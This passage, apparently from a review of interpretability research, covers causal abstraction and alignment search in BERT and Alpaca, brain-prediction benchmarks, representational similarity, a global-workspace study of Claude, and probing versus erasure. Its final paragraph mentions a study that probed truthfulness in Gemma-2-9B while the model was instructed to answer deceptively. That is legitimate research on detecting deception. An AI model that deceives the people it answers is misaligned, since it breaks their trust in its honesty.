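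Geiger and colleagues next studied sentences with several quantifiers, such as "every baker eats no bread". Their algorithm compares matching words in the two sentences, combines the results into relations between phrases, and continues up a tree until it reaches the relation between the sentences. BERT scored 88.5 percent on this task and a recurrent network scored 46.3 percent. For almost every step in the tree, the algorithm correctly predicted the effects of swaps in BERT on a sizable subset of the 1,000 examples tested. The subsets for the recurrent network were much smaller. Linear probes found the relation between the sentences' objects at nearly every location, but swaps had the predicted effect at only a few.

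BERT's training data included pairs of phrases labeled with the relations that the algorithm computes in its intermediate steps, which helped it learn this structure. Without these pairs, its accuracy fell to 54.5 percent. The recurrent network was also trained on them but developed the structure much less than BERT did.

### Learning where to swap

Both studies assumed that each variable had its own neurons or its own vector. This assumption can hide an algorithm that the network does follow. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023) demonstrate the problem in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* with a network that outputs "true" only if both of its inputs are 1. It has two hidden units,

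h₁ = x₁ cos 20° − x₂ sin 20°

h₂ = x₁ sin 20° + x₂ cos 20°

and it answers "true" if h₁ + h₂ is more than 1.8. Suppose a researcher assigns the first input to h₁. With (0, 1) as base and (1, 1) as source, the algorithm predicts that swapping the first input will change the answer to "true". But h₁ becomes 0.60 while h₂ stays at 0.94, and their sum is only 1.54, so the answer is still "false". The swap fails because each unit contains a mixture of both inputs.

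The weights rotate the inputs by 20 degrees. If the researcher rotates the activations back, one coordinate equals the first input and the other equals the second. Swapping the first coordinate and then restoring the rotation gives h₁ + h₂ = 1.88, and the answer changes to "true" as predicted.

In a large network nobody knows the right rotation in advance, so distributed alignment search learns one. The researcher picks a layer and the number of coordinates that each variable may occupy. If h_b and h_s are the layer's activation vectors for the base and the source, the swap produces

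h* = R⁻¹[(1 − m) ∘ Rh_b + m ∘ Rh_s]

R is the rotation, m is a list with a 1 for each coordinate to swap and a 0 for the rest, and ∘ multiplies two lists entry by entry. The researcher replaces h_b with h*, runs the remaining layers and compares the output with the algorithm's prediction. Training adjusts R to reduce the errors. The network's weights and the algorithm's rules stay fixed, so training can only find a better place to swap.

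A rotation loses no information, so the coordinates outside the swap keep exactly the values they had for the base. Other reversible transformations would also work in principle but are harder to train. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) describes this more general form of the method, which replaces R with any learned reversible function and sets aside the leftover coordinates for activity that does not affect behavior.

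Geiger and colleagues tested distributed alignment search on a small network that compares two pairs of objects. The network should answer "true" if both pairs match or neither does, so (A, A, B, B) and (A, B, C, D) are true and (A, B, C, C) is false. The obvious algorithm first decides whether each pair matches and then compares the two results. In the network's first layer, the search reached an interchange intervention accuracy of 1.00 for this algorithm. The best score without a learned rotation was 0.73, and guessing would give about 0.50. A rival algorithm that only stores the first object and does all the comparing in the last step scored close to guessing, although it also solves the task. These scores are the best of three runs, measured on the same data used to train the rotation.

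They also applied the search to BERT and the negation task, where the algorithm again reached 1.00. A second search then split the supposed representation of the relation between the two nouns into separate representations of each noun, with an accuracy of up to 0.98. At that point BERT had only placed the two nouns side by side, without computing the relation between them. In the network that compares pairs, the same kind of check found no trace of the first object in the representation of "this pair matches". Researchers can therefore get a perfect score and still misdescribe what a variable contains if they don't check whether it splits into simpler parts.

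### Price limits in Alpaca

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2023) extended the search to a model with 7 billion parameters in *Interpretability at Scale*. The original method requires the researcher to guess how many coordinates a variable occupies, and trying every number is too slow for a large model. Boundless distributed alignment search also learns this number. The entries of m start between 0 and 1, and training moves the edges of the swapped region while gradually pushing each entry to 0 or 1.

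The model was Alpaca, a version of Meta's LLaMA trained to follow instructions. The prompt gave a lower and an upper price and told Alpaca to say yes only if an item's cost was between them. Wu and colleagues limited the gap between the two prices to a range in which Alpaca did well, answering correctly 85 percent of the time. They wrote down four algorithms that would each solve the task perfectly, and searched seven of Alpaca's 32 layers for the algorithms' variables.

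| Algorithm's intermediate variables | Best interchange intervention accuracy | Random rotation |
|---|---|---|
| Is the cost above the lower limit? | 0.90 | about 0.50 |
| Is it above the lower limit? Is it below the upper limit? | 0.86 | about 0.50 |
| The midpoint between the limits | 0.70 | about 0.60 |
| The two limits, stored as one interval | 0.72 | about 0.60 |

The first two algorithms do clearly better than the other two, especially compared with a random rotation. The first is a less detailed version of the second that leaves the check against the upper limit to the final step, so the two do not compete. The first algorithm's score can exceed Alpaca's accuracy of 0.85 because a swap sometimes puts the model in a state from which it answers better.

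The results of the two comparisons appeared around layer 10, shortly after the model had read the cost, and later at the last token before the answer. Each variable took up only 5 to 10 percent of the representation. A rotation trained on one pair of price limits scored 0.95 on another pair. Scores were 0.83 both when irrelevant text came before the instruction and when the model had to answer "True" or "False" instead of "yes" or "no". These scores are better evidence than the original ones, since a rotation that merely exploited quirks of the training examples should have failed on new examples.

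Wu and colleagues ran the search on a LLaMA model with random weights, which could not do the task at all. The search still scored 69 percent, slightly above the 66 percent from always predicting the most common answer, but its score fell to zero in the transfer tests. Geiger and colleagues had likewise found that the search could steer a random network if its hidden layer was far larger than its input. A major dispute about the method is now whether a flexible enough alignment makes such matches trivial or illusory.

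Success is also more informative than failure in these experiments. A perfect score identifies a correct causal structure, though perhaps not the only one. A low score may mean that the network works differently, that it stores the variable in a form no rotation can isolate, or that nobody thought of the right algorithm.

### One theory for many methods

The formal theory did not at first cover the swaps that distributed alignment search makes. A standard intervention replaces a neuron's computed value with a fixed one. If two variables share neurons, fixing the neurons for one variable overwrites the other. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues fill this gap in *Causal Abstraction* (*Journal of Machine Learning Research*, 2025) by defining a broader class of interventions that turn a component's old rule into a new one, so part of the old computation can remain.

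Such a broad class needs limits, or nothing would count as a separate variable. The theory therefore requires that interventions on different features give the same result in either order, and that a second intervention on a feature overrides the first. Any features that meet these conditions after a reversible translation of the activations can serve as units of analysis, whether they are single neurons, directions or attention heads. The theory does not require features to be directions in activation space, a common assumption that Geiger and colleagues consider too restrictive.

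They also show that every abstraction of this kind consists of three operations. One drops the parts of the network that correspond to nothing in the algorithm, another merges groups of neurons into single variables, and the third merges many activation values into one value, such as "true". They demonstrate all three on a network whose weights they set by hand, so they can check every swap against a known answer.

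The larger claim is that causal abstraction gives a common language to methods that developed separately. Mediation analysis becomes a test of an algorithm with three variables in a chain: input, mediator and output. Ablation, which removes part of a network, becomes a test of an algorithm with a binary variable that is on when the part is removed. The search for circuits can be described in the same way. Sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks that rewrite activations as sums of a few features from a large dictionary, count as approximate translations because in practice they never reproduce the activations exactly. A linear probe supplies directions that researchers can test with swaps. Even LIME, which approximates a model's behavior without looking inside it, fits as an algorithm with only an input and an output.

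The common language also allows for degrees of faithfulness, which is how closely an explanation describes the process that produced the output. Researchers can measure faithfulness in different ways, depending on which interventions they test, how they compare the results and whether they report an average or the worst case. Interchange intervention accuracy is one such measure.

Some methods that fit the theory explain less than others. Ablation corresponds to an algorithm with a switch labeled "concept removed" but no variable for the concept itself, so, as Geiger and colleagues point out, it can show that a network uses a concept but not how. They make a similar point about steering, in which researchers add a vector to the activations to change a model's behavior. Steering can push activations to values that no input would produce, so it may control a network without revealing how the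 network reasons.

### What researchers need before they start

*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), which examines whether such explanations are unique, calls this strategy "what-then-where". Researchers first say what the algorithm is and then look for where the network carries it out. They need a task with a known candidate algorithm, and the best candidates come from arithmetic, logic, linguistics and cognitive science. Nobody has an algorithm to propose for writing a poem or giving advice. The network must also do the task well, or there is no consistent behavior to explain.

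Researchers must choose the inputs as carefully as the algorithm. A swap that should leave the output unchanged is weak evidence, because it would also succeed at a location that has no effect on the output, so the study of quantifiers required every matching group to include swaps that should change the answer. The inputs must also distinguish the hypothesis from its rivals. In the cabinet example, swapping in the state from "The key to the cabinets" cannot show whether the model stores the number of the subject's head or of the first noun, because "key" is both. A better test uses "The key to the cabinets" as the base and "Inside the cabinet the keys" as the source. The verb should change to "are" if the model stores the number of the head and remain "is" if it stores the number of the first noun. Researchers have since used such swaps on a range of grammatical constructions.

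Any set of neurons or directions could hold a variable, so the number of possible alignments is enormous. The Stanford AI Lab says its researchers narrowed the search by using probes to pick out promising locations before testing them with swaps. In this tradition, information that a probe can decode is a useful clue but does not count as an explanation.

Once a task has a known algorithm, researchers can also compare methods for finding its variables. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark for this, with four tasks and five models. The tasks include arithmetic, multiple-choice questions, and working out which of two people in a sentence receives something. One part scores methods for finding the components and connections that matter most for a task. The best were attribution methods, which estimate the effect of each connection, and methods that learn which connections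 to keep. The other part scores methods for locating a given variable of an algorithm inside a layer. Distributed alignment search did best there, and the features of sparse autoencoders were no better than plain neurons. The comparison favors alignment search to some extent, because it trains on swaps like those in the test, while a sparse autoencoder learns its features without any information about the variable researchers will look for.

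## Prediction and representational similarity as neuroscience-style standards

For many abilities, nobody can write down an algorithm to test. People can recognize a chair from almost any angle, in poor light or partly hidden, but cannot say how they do it. Neuroscientists can briefly describe only the early stages of visual processing, where many neurons in V1, the first visual area of the cortex, detect edges. Describing neurons in higher areas by the shapes that excite them most has had limited success in predicting their responses.

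Many neuroscientists judge a theory by how well it predicts responses to new stimuli. Researchers can adjust a verbal account of a brain area to fit results after the fact, but a model that predicts a number for each neuron's response to each image can be wrong about any of those responses. This test can also distinguish between models that behave identically, since their internal activity may match the brain's to different degrees. If a system is too complicated for a short description, as Lillicrap and Kording suspect of trained networks, its most predictive model is the best theory available.

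Under a related standard, two systems match if they treat the same inputs as similar to each other. If a network and a brain area both respond almost identically to two faces but very differently to a face and a chair, they make the same distinction, even if no unit in one corresponds to a unit in the other.

### How an encoding model works

An encoding model predicts measured activity, usually a brain's, from features of the input, which is the reverse of what a probe does. These features are often the activations of an artificial network given the same input.

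Suppose researchers want to know whether a language model accounts for brain activity during reading. They show people several hundred sentences, including "The keys to the cabinet are old", and record the response at many sites in the brain. They run the same sentences through the model and save one layer's activations as features. For each site, they then look for weights that turn the features into the responses:

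y = Xw + ε

Here y lists the site's responses, X has one row of features per sentence, w contains the weights and ε is noise. A layer may have thousands of activations, far more than there are sentences, so many choices of w fit the data perfectly, noise included. Researchers therefore regularize the regression, which means that they restrict the weights. A common method, ridge regression, minimizes

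‖y − Xw‖² + λ‖w‖²

The first term is the prediction error. The second penalizes large weights, and λ sets the size of the penalty. Finally, the researchers predict the responses to sentences they left out of the fitting and correlate the predictions with the measured responses.

Even a perfect model would not reach a correlation of 1, because a brain responds a little differently each time it receives the same stimulus. The noise ceiling is an estimate of the best possible score. To find it, researchers present each stimulus many times, split the repetitions into two halves and correlate the halves. One standard correction is

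r = r_st / √(r_ss r_tt)

where r_st is the raw correlation between model and data, r_tt is the correlation between the two halves of the data, and r_ss is the same quantity for the model, which is 1 if the model always gives the same output. If the halves correlate at 0.64 and the model's raw score is 0.60, the corrected score is 0.60 / 0.80 = 0.75.

### Monkey visual cortex

Yamins, Hong and colleagues made this standard influential with *Performance-optimized hierarchical models predict neural responses in higher visual cortex* (2014). They showed two macaques 5,760 images of animals, chairs, faces and other objects, placed on unrelated backgrounds at many positions, sizes and angles. They recorded from 168 sites in inferior temporal cortex (IT), the highest area of the pathway for recognizing objects, and 128 in V4, which supplies most of IT's input.

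They first compared nearly 6,000 small networks. They measured how well a linear classifier could distinguish the object categories using each network's outputs, and how well the same outputs predicted responses at the IT sites. The two scores correlated at 0.55 among networks with randomly chosen designs and at 0.78 among networks that a search had optimized for categorization. The best categorizers predicted IT responses as well as networks optimized for predicting them.

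Yamins and colleagues then built a larger network that matched human performance, choosing its design on images of entirely different objects. They used the neural data only to fit the final regression weights. The network's top layer explained 48.5 percent of the explainable variance in IT, nearly twice as much as the best earlier model. The layer below it explained 51.7 percent in V4, more than the top or bottom layer did, although nothing in the network's construction was based on V4. IT neurons partly signal an object's category, so any good categorizer might predict them to some extent. To check this, the researchers tested a hypothetical model with perfect category information, which predicted IT responses better than chance but much worse than the network did.

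They conclude that IT responds as it does because evolution and development selected for recognition, and that V4 responds as it does because it has to supply IT with useful input. In Marr's terms, this explanation starts at the computational level, and it does not list the shapes each neuron detects.

Later studies often find the same order of layers, but not in every network. In *Inconsistencies between human and macaque lesion data can be resolved*, the earlier layers of a recognition network predicted V4 better and the later layers predicted IT better, with noise-corrected correlations peaking at 0.95 for V4 and 0.88 for IT. *Diverse task-driven modeling of macaque V4 reveals functional specialization towards semantic tasks* compared networks trained on different tasks. In most of them, the layer that best predicted V1 was lower than the one that best predicted V4. But the same layer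 was best for both areas in an untrained network and in a few of the trained ones, such as those trained to find edges or solve jigsaws.

### Brain-Score

If networks that recognize images better also predict neural responses better, researchers could just wait for engineers to improve the networks. *Brain-Score* (Schrimpf, Kubilius and colleagues, 2018) tested whether this relationship still held. Its benchmark averages three scores. Two are correlations between predicted and measured responses, one for V4 and one for IT. The third measures whether the same images are difficult for a network as for people, so a network that never makes a mistake cannot get a perfect score. Accuracy below refers to ImageNet, a standard test of image recognition.

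| Network | Accuracy (percent) | V4 | IT | Behavior | Brain-Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 57.7 | .631 | .589 | .245 | .488 |
| DenseNet-169 | 75.9 | .663 | .606 | .378 | .549 |
| PNASNet | 82.9 | .644 | .590 | .351 | .528 |
| Noise ceiling | | .892 | .817 | .497 | |

DenseNet-169 had the highest overall Brain-Score. Accuracy and Brain-Score correlated at 0.92 among networks below 70 percent accuracy, but not significantly among those above it. PNASNet, the most accurate network tested, ranked thirteenth. AlexNet's deficit was mostly in behavior, and its neural scores were close to those of much better networks.

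All the networks scored well below the ceilings. Part of that gap may not reflect flaws in the networks, because the neural ceilings measure how consistently individual neurons in two monkeys respond, and no single model can be expected to reproduce each animal's peculiarities.

Schrimpf and colleagues state the predictive standard plainly when they call the network that best emulates the brain the "current best understanding of how the brain actually works". They caution that a score shows that one model is better than another but not why. Researchers can look for the reason by changing a model and scoring it again. In *Brain-Like Object Recognition with High-Performing Shallow Recurrent ANNs*, Kubilius, Schrimpf and colleagues did this with variants of a small network called CORnet-S. The main predictor of a high score was recurrence, meaning connections that feed a layer's output back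 into it.

Schrimpf, Blank and colleagues (2021), in *The neural architecture of language*, applied the approach to 43 language models and recordings from people who read sentences or listened to stories. The best model, a large version of GPT-2, explained close to 100 percent of the explainable variance in both sets of sentence-reading data, but much less in the story data. Models that predicted the next word better tended to predict brain activity better (a correlation of 0.44), whereas scores on other language tasks showed no such relationship. Schrimpf and colleagues took this as evidence that the human language system is adapted to prediction. The correlation is modest, though, and some untrained models also predicted brain activity fairly well, so part of the match comes from the models' architecture. Researchers disagree about whether such scores amount to understanding.

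### Comparing representations by their geometry

Representational similarity analysis (RSA), which Kriegeskorte, Mur and Bandettini introduced in 2008, compares two systems without needing regression. Researchers present the same stimuli to both systems and calculate how different each system's responses are for every pair of stimuli. They put each system's differences in a representational dissimilarity matrix, a table with a row and a column for every stimulus, and then compare the two matrices.

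Suppose a reader sees three phrases: "the keys to the cabinet" (A), "the keys to the cabinets" (B) and "the key to the cabinet" (C). Three sites in the reader's brain respond with (10, 4, 6) to A, (10, 6, 6) to B and (2, 4, 12) to C. A network with two units responds to the same phrases with (4, 1), (4, 2) and (1, 1), and a second network responds with (1, 1), (4, 1) and (1, 2). The brain sites don't correspond to the networks' units, and there are more sites than units, but the distances between responses can still be compared.

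| Pair | Brain | First network | Second network |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B (same head) | 2.0 | 1.0 | 3.0 |
| A and C (same last noun) | 10.0 | 3.0 | 1.0 |
| B and C (both differ) | 10.2 | 3.2 | 3.2 |

The brain and the first network rank the pairs in the same order, so their rank correlation is 1. Both represent phrases with the same head as similar. The second network groups phrases by their last noun, and its correlation with the brain is 0.5. Three pairs are far too few to support a conclusion, but the number of pairs grows quickly with the number of stimuli, and 92 stimuli give 4,186 pairs.

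In a well-known 2008 study, Kriegeskorte and colleagues compared how monkeys and people responded to the same images. They had recordings from single neurons in the monkeys and brain scans of the people, so they could not match the measurements one to one. Instead, they built a matrix for each species of the differences between responses to each pair of images. The two matrices were similar, with a clear division between animate and inanimate objects.

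Yamins and colleagues also used RSA. Their network left about half the explainable variance of single IT sites unexplained, but the match between the matrix computed from its predictions and IT's own matrix came close to the noise ceiling. They suggest that much of what the network misses in single neurons may not matter for recognition. They compared the matrices after fitting the network to IT by regression, but the match also held for categories left out of the fitting.

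Exact distances may contain more detail than a comparison needs. If a system can already tell two stimuli apart almost perfectly, moving their representations farther apart makes little practical difference. In *Topological Representational Similarity Analysis in Brains and Beyond*, Lin (2023) therefore compresses very small and very large distances and keeps the differences among intermediate ones. Lin could identify brain regions and network layers about as accurately from the modified distance matrices as from the originals.

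Researchers compare artificial networks with each other in a similar way. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, proposed centered kernel alignment, or CKA. Let X and Y contain two layers' activations for the same inputs, with one row per input, after subtracting each unit's average. The matrices K = XXᵀ and L = YYᵀ then record how similar each layer's activations are for every pair of inputs, and

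CKA = ⟨K, L⟩ / (‖K‖ ‖L‖)

The numerator is the sum of the products of matching entries in K and L. The denominator scales the result to between 0 and 1. Kornblith and colleagues trained ten copies of an image-recognition network from different random weights and checked whether each layer was most similar to the layer at the same depth in another copy. It was 99.3 percent of the time when they measured similarity with CKA, but only 45.4 percent of the time with linear regression.

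CKA stays the same if the activations are rotated or all multiplied by one number, but changes if some directions are stretched more than others. Regression can undo any such stretching with its weights, so it tests whether one system's responses can be computed from the other's by weighted sums, while CKA and RSA test whether the two already have the same geometry.

### A philosophical defense of predictive models

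One objection to explaining a brain by a network with millions of weights is that it replaces one system we don't understand with another. Cao and Yamins answered this in the two-part *Explanatory Models in Neuroscience* (2021). Philosophers of science often say that the parts of a mechanistic explanation must map onto the parts of the thing it explains. Cao and Yamins accept this, but point out that no two brains match neuron for neuron either. Neuroscientists need some transformation, such as a linear regression, to relate one monkey's inferior temporal cortex to another's. Cao and Yamins argue that the same kind of transformation, but nothing more flexible, may be used to relate a model to a brain. In their view, a network that can perform the task and whose layers map onto brain areas in this way is a mechanistic model at a suitable level of abstraction.

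They also argue that researchers can understand such a model through the constraints that shaped it, namely its architecture, its task and the way it learns, even if it can't be reduced to a short algorithm. Hard tasks have fewer solutions than easy ones, so systems that solve a hard task under similar constraints are more likely to work alike. They use this to explain why a network trained only to recognize objects should resemble IT. The argument depends on tasks being hard enough to rule out most alternatives, and on the network and the brain facing similar constraints. Under this standard, an explanation of how a network recognizes a chair accounts for why the network has its representations, without listing the steps it carries out.

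### Mechanism and ablation within neuroscience

Other neuroscientists do want an explanation to include the steps of the computation. In *NeuroAI for AI Safety*, Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues (2024) find current proposals at all three of Marr's levels, from inferring the brain's objectives to simulating its neurons in biophysical detail.

One search for mechanism treats a recurrent network as a dynamical system, whose state moves through a space with one dimension per unit. Sussillo and Barak (2013), in *Opening the Black Box*, write the speed and direction of this movement as F(x) for a state x, and look for states that minimize

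q(x) = ½‖F(x)‖²

If q is zero, the network's state is at a fixed point and does not change. Near such a point, a linear approximation describes how the state changes, and researchers know how to analyze linear systems.

They trained one network to remember three bits. Each of three inputs occasionally sent a pulse of +1 or −1, and the network had to keep reporting the sign of the latest pulse on each. They found eight stable fixed points, one for each combination of the three signs. Between them were saddle points, which attract the network's state from most directions but push it away along a few. A pulse moves the state past a saddle and toward a new stable point. This account explains how the network stores and changes a memory, which a high encoding score would not do.

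Neuroscientists also ask which parts of a system an ability depends on. They locate the human language network by comparing brain responses to sentences with responses to lists of made-up words. *The LLM Language Network* (AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues, 2025) applied this test, called a localizer, to 18 language models and selected the units that responded more strongly to sentences. Ablating these units severely damaged performance on language tasks, while ablating the same number of random units did not. The selected units also matched recordings from the human language network better than random ones. Similar localizers for reasoning and social understanding found specialized units in some models but not others. As with other ablations, the result shows that the selected units matter for language but doesn't show what they compute.

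### A global workspace in language models

In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), Gurnee and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic tested global workspace theory, a theory from neuroscience, in the company's Claude models. According to the theory, the brain has many specialized processors that work in parallel without awareness. A small part of their information enters a shared workspace, which makes it available to all of them, and people can then report it and reason with it. The researchers looked for representations with these functions in the models, but took no position on whether the models have subjective experience.

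They began with reportability. Their tool, the Jacobian lens, measures how a small change to the activations h at layer ℓ and position t affects the final layer at that position and later ones (t′), averaged over positions and 1,000 texts:

J_ℓ = E[∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t]

Multiplying an activation vector by this matrix, and then by the model's output weights, gives a score for every token in the vocabulary. The high-scoring tokens are those the activation vector generally disposes the model to say, now or later. Each token therefore has its own direction at each layer. Gurnee and colleagues call combinations of a few such directions the J-space, which accounts for less than 10 percent of the variance in activations.

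Claude Sonnet 4.5 completes "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" with "8". The lens shows "spider" in the middle layers, although the word is in neither the prompt nor the answer. Swapping the direction for "spider" with the one for "ant" changes the answer to "6". Across 50 similar two-step questions, such swaps produced the predicted answer 70 percent of the time.

The lens selects directions for their effect on output, so those directions are almost certain to be linked to verbal report. A better test is whether they also matter for silent reasoning when researchers find the concept by other means. Gurnee and colleagues therefore built representations of the intermediate concepts without the lens and split each into a part inside the J-space and a remainder. The J-space part accounted for only 10 to 15 percent of the variance, but swapping it changed the answer as predicted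 in 61 percent of trials. Swapping the remainder did so in 28 percent of trials, and in only 6 percent once they stopped the concept from re-entering the J-space.

Many tasks do not use the J-space. When the researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space while the model read a Spanish passage, the model called the language French and named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez as a famous author in that language. But it still wrote fluent Spanish when asked to continue the passage. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) reports that removing the most active J-space contents left multiple-choice performance roughly intact but reduced multi-step reasoning performance to near zero.

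The evidence that many processes share one representation is weaker. The researchers swapped the model's representation of one country, month, animal or number for another in prompts that asked for different facts about it. The predicted answer ranked first in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when they doubled the swap's strength. Swaps worked best for countries and poorly for numbers, perhaps because the model handles small numbers outside the J-space or in a form the lens does not capture.

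CKA between layers showed an early block, a long middle block and a short final block, with workspace-like behavior only in the middle one. The theory also predicts "ignition", a sudden, all-or-none entry into the workspace. The researchers tested for this by giving the model mixtures of two country names. In early layers, the activations changed smoothly with the proportions, but from about 38 percent of the way through the network, they jumped from one country to the other. This measurement did not depend on the lens.

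Dehaene and Naccache (2026), two neuroscientists who helped develop the theory, commented at Anthropic's invitation in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* They call the finding a landmark but list several differences from the brain. The brain sustains its workspace through recurrent loops, while a transformer passes information through its layers once for each token. In the theory, the workspace also has dedicated neurons with long connections, but the J-space shares its units with everything else in the model. About 25 of its directions can be active at once, compared with three or four items in human working memory, though many of these directions are facets of one idea. When the model processed lists of unrelated words, only about six remained in the J-space.

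Dehaene and Naccache also proposed giving Claude tests that neuroscientists use on people. One is based on the finding that people can learn to link two events separated by a gap only if they are aware of the first. In Claude's version, the first word of a sequence determines the last, with a varying number of other words in between. In preliminary results, ablating the J-space made Claude worse at predicting the last word when the gap was long, but not when the two words were adjacent.

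## Does finding information in a network show that the network uses it?

Researchers who demand interventions deny that decoding a property from a layer shows that the network relies on it there, though those who decode one are often tempted to draw that conclusion. *Understanding AI from the Inside* does not count probing alone as mechanistic interpretability, partly because later layers may never use what the probe finds.

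### How the inference can fail

Suppose a layer has two units. After the model reads "The keys to the cabinet", the first unit outputs 1 if the head of the subject is plural and 0 if it is singular. The second does the same for the most recent noun. The activations are therefore (1, 0). The next layer computes

s = 2h₁ + 0h₂ − 1

and the model chooses "are" if s is positive. A probe can read the number of "cabinet" from the second unit with perfect accuracy, but changing that unit from 0 to 1 leaves s at 1. The number of the last noun is decodable, and the model ignores it.

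A probe can also mislead researchers about which property they have found. Most sentences contain no attractor, so a probe trained on them to predict the subject's number could put all its weight on the second unit. Its predictions would usually be right, and the researcher would think the probe had found the representation the network uses for agreement.

### Properties a task does not need

In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) tested whether trained networks keep information they have no use for. They took a large collection of sentence pairs for natural-language inference and kept only pairs in which both main verbs were in the past tense, which left 69,652 for training. Tense never varies in these pairs, so it cannot help a network decide whether one sentence follows from the other. The researchers also built two similar sets, one with only singular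 subjects and one with only singular objects. For comparison, they trained networks on the same number of pairs from the full collection.

They then probed all the networks with sentences in which the property did vary. The probe identified tense correctly 82.8 percent of the time in a recurrent network trained without variation in tense, and 82.9 percent of the time in the same kind of network after ordinary training. Guessing would give 50 percent. For the number of the subject, the figures were 78.8 and 79.5 percent. The probe could not have succeeded by memorizing words, because the words that carried the property in its test sentences did not occur in its training sentences.

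Much of the information came from the word vectors the networks started with, which had already been trained on other text. With random starting vectors, probe accuracy on tense in the same type of network fell from 82.5 to 61.4 percent. Even then, probes did about as well on networks whose task didn't require tense as on the comparison networks.

Ravichander and colleagues used an artificial task to make clear which information the network needed. The network had to decide whether two strings of letters began with the same letter, "a" or "b". The researchers inserted a "c" at a random later position in half the strings. The "c" had no bearing on the answer, but a probe could still detect it well above chance. When they gave the network smaller vectors, the probe did worse, while accuracy on the task stayed the same. Larger vectors may leave enough room that the network doesn't need to discard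 irrelevant information.

These experiments show that being able to decode information from a network is not enough to establish that the network uses it. They tested small recurrent networks and sums of word vectors, so they do not show how often transformers keep useless information.

### Erasing a property

If a network uses a property, removing it should make the network worse at its task. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) tested BERT this way. Researchers call the general technique concept erasure.

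They began by training a linear classifier to predict the property. They then removed from every activation vector the part that the classifier reads. If the classifier reads a single direction w, the new vector is

h′ = h − (w·h / w·w) w

For example, if h is (3, 1) and w is (1, 1), then w·h is 4 and w·w is 2, so h′ is (1, −1). The classifier now computes 1 − 1 = 0, as it does for any vector treated this way. But a network may encode the property in several directions, so a new classifier may still detect it. Elazar and colleagues therefore repeated the two steps until a new classifier did barely better than always choosing the most common label. Erasing information about 12 broad parts of speech took 22 rounds and removed 264 of BERT's 768 dimensions.

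They passed the altered vectors to BERT's output layer and counted how often it still predicted the right word. They also removed the same number of random directions for comparison, because removing hundreds of dimensions harms predictions regardless of what information those dimensions contain. The results below are for the last layer, with the words visible in the input. In this setting, BERT was right about 94 percent of the time before any removal. All figures except the number of directions are percentages.

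| Property | Probe accuracy | Directions removed | Word prediction, random removal | Word prediction, erasure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type of grammatical dependency | 76.0 | 738 | 12.3 | 7.1 |
| Detailed part of speech | 89.5 | 585 | 56.5 | 12.3 |
| Broad part of speech | 92.3 | 264 | 89.7 | 61.9 |
| Type of named entity | 93.5 | 133 | 92.6 | 83.1 |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1 | 36 | 93.8 | 94.2 |
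| End of a phrase | 83.1 | 22 | 93.9 | 94.3 |

BERT clearly depends on parts of speech at this point. Phrase boundaries are also easy to decode, but erasing them does no harm. Elazar and colleagues suggest that BERT may use them in earlier layers.

They also conclude that grammatical dependencies are important, but the evidence for this is weaker. Removing 738 random directions destroys nearly all of BERT's ability to predict words, and erasing the dependency information lowers accuracy by only about 5 points more. When they hid the word to be predicted, as in BERT's training, random removal and erasure gave the same accuracy, 4.67 percent.

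The correlation between probe accuracy and the damage from erasure was close to zero, but six properties are too few to rule out a fairly strong relationship. The phrase boundaries are better evidence than the correlation, because a probe finds them even though the output layer does not need them.

Erasure can also show what a network uses a property for. When BERT had to predict hidden words, erasing information about broad parts of speech reduced its accuracy on conjunctions from 78 to 4 percent and on determiners such as "the" from 82 to 17 percent. Its accuracy on nouns fell only from 43 to 34 percent. After the erasure, BERT put words such as "rotate" and "say" where "and" and "of" belonged.

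A property did not always matter most in the layer where earlier work had placed it. Tenney and colleagues had placed parts of speech early in BERT. But when the words were visible, erasing part-of-speech information did the most damage in layer 11 of 12, about 41 points more than random removal. Probes could decode parts of speech in every layer with over 80 percent accuracy. The comparison with the earlier work is not exact, because the earlier figures came mainly from a larger BERT.

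An ideal erasure would remove all of the property and nothing else. The method used here removes only what linear classifiers can find, and probes on later layers could sometimes recover the property. So even if erasing a property does not hurt performance, the network may still use it. The method can also remove other information that tends to occur with the property. To check for this, Elazar and colleagues gave BERT the correct labels back and retrained its output layer. Accuracy returned to at least its level before erasure for most properties, but only to 73.8 percent for dependencies, which shows that erasing dependencies had removed more than intended.

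### Correcting a model with a probe

Researchers can also change a property instead of removing it. In *Under the Hood*, Giulianelli, Harding and colleagues (2018) did this with a recurrent language model that made mistakes in subject-verb agreement. In sentences where the model preferred the wrong verb, probes were already less accurate at the subject, before the model had reached any attractor, which suggested where to intervene.

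They stopped the model just after the subject and let a probe predict whether the verb should be singular or plural. They measured the probe's error E against the correct answer and adjusted the activations a to reduce it:

a′ = a − 0.5 ∂E/∂a

The derivative shows how a small change in each activation would affect the error. The model then processed the rest of the sentence as usual. It gave the correct verb a higher probability than the incorrect one in 85.4 percent of ordinary sentences, up from 78.1 percent, and in 75.6 percent of nonsense sentences with the same grammar, up from 70.7 percent.

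The gains amount to 3 of the 41 ordinary sentences and 18 of the 369 nonsense ones, and they depended on the researchers supplying the correct grammatical number each time. The experiment is evidence that later steps of the model use some of the same information as the probe. If the probe had relied entirely on something like the unused unit in the earlier example, correcting it would not have changed the model's output.

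### Mismatches in newer models

A model may not use everything that contributes to a probe's direction, even when that direction affects its behavior. *Decodability is Not Causality* (Tiwari, Davis and colleagues, 2026) examined a probe for truthfulness in Google's Gemma-2-9B model, which was instructed to answer factual questions deceptively. The paper ranked the features of a sparse autoencoder twice, once by how closely each matched the probe's direction and once by how sensitive the model's choice between "True" and "False" was to each. Only 12 features were in the top 100 of both rankings.

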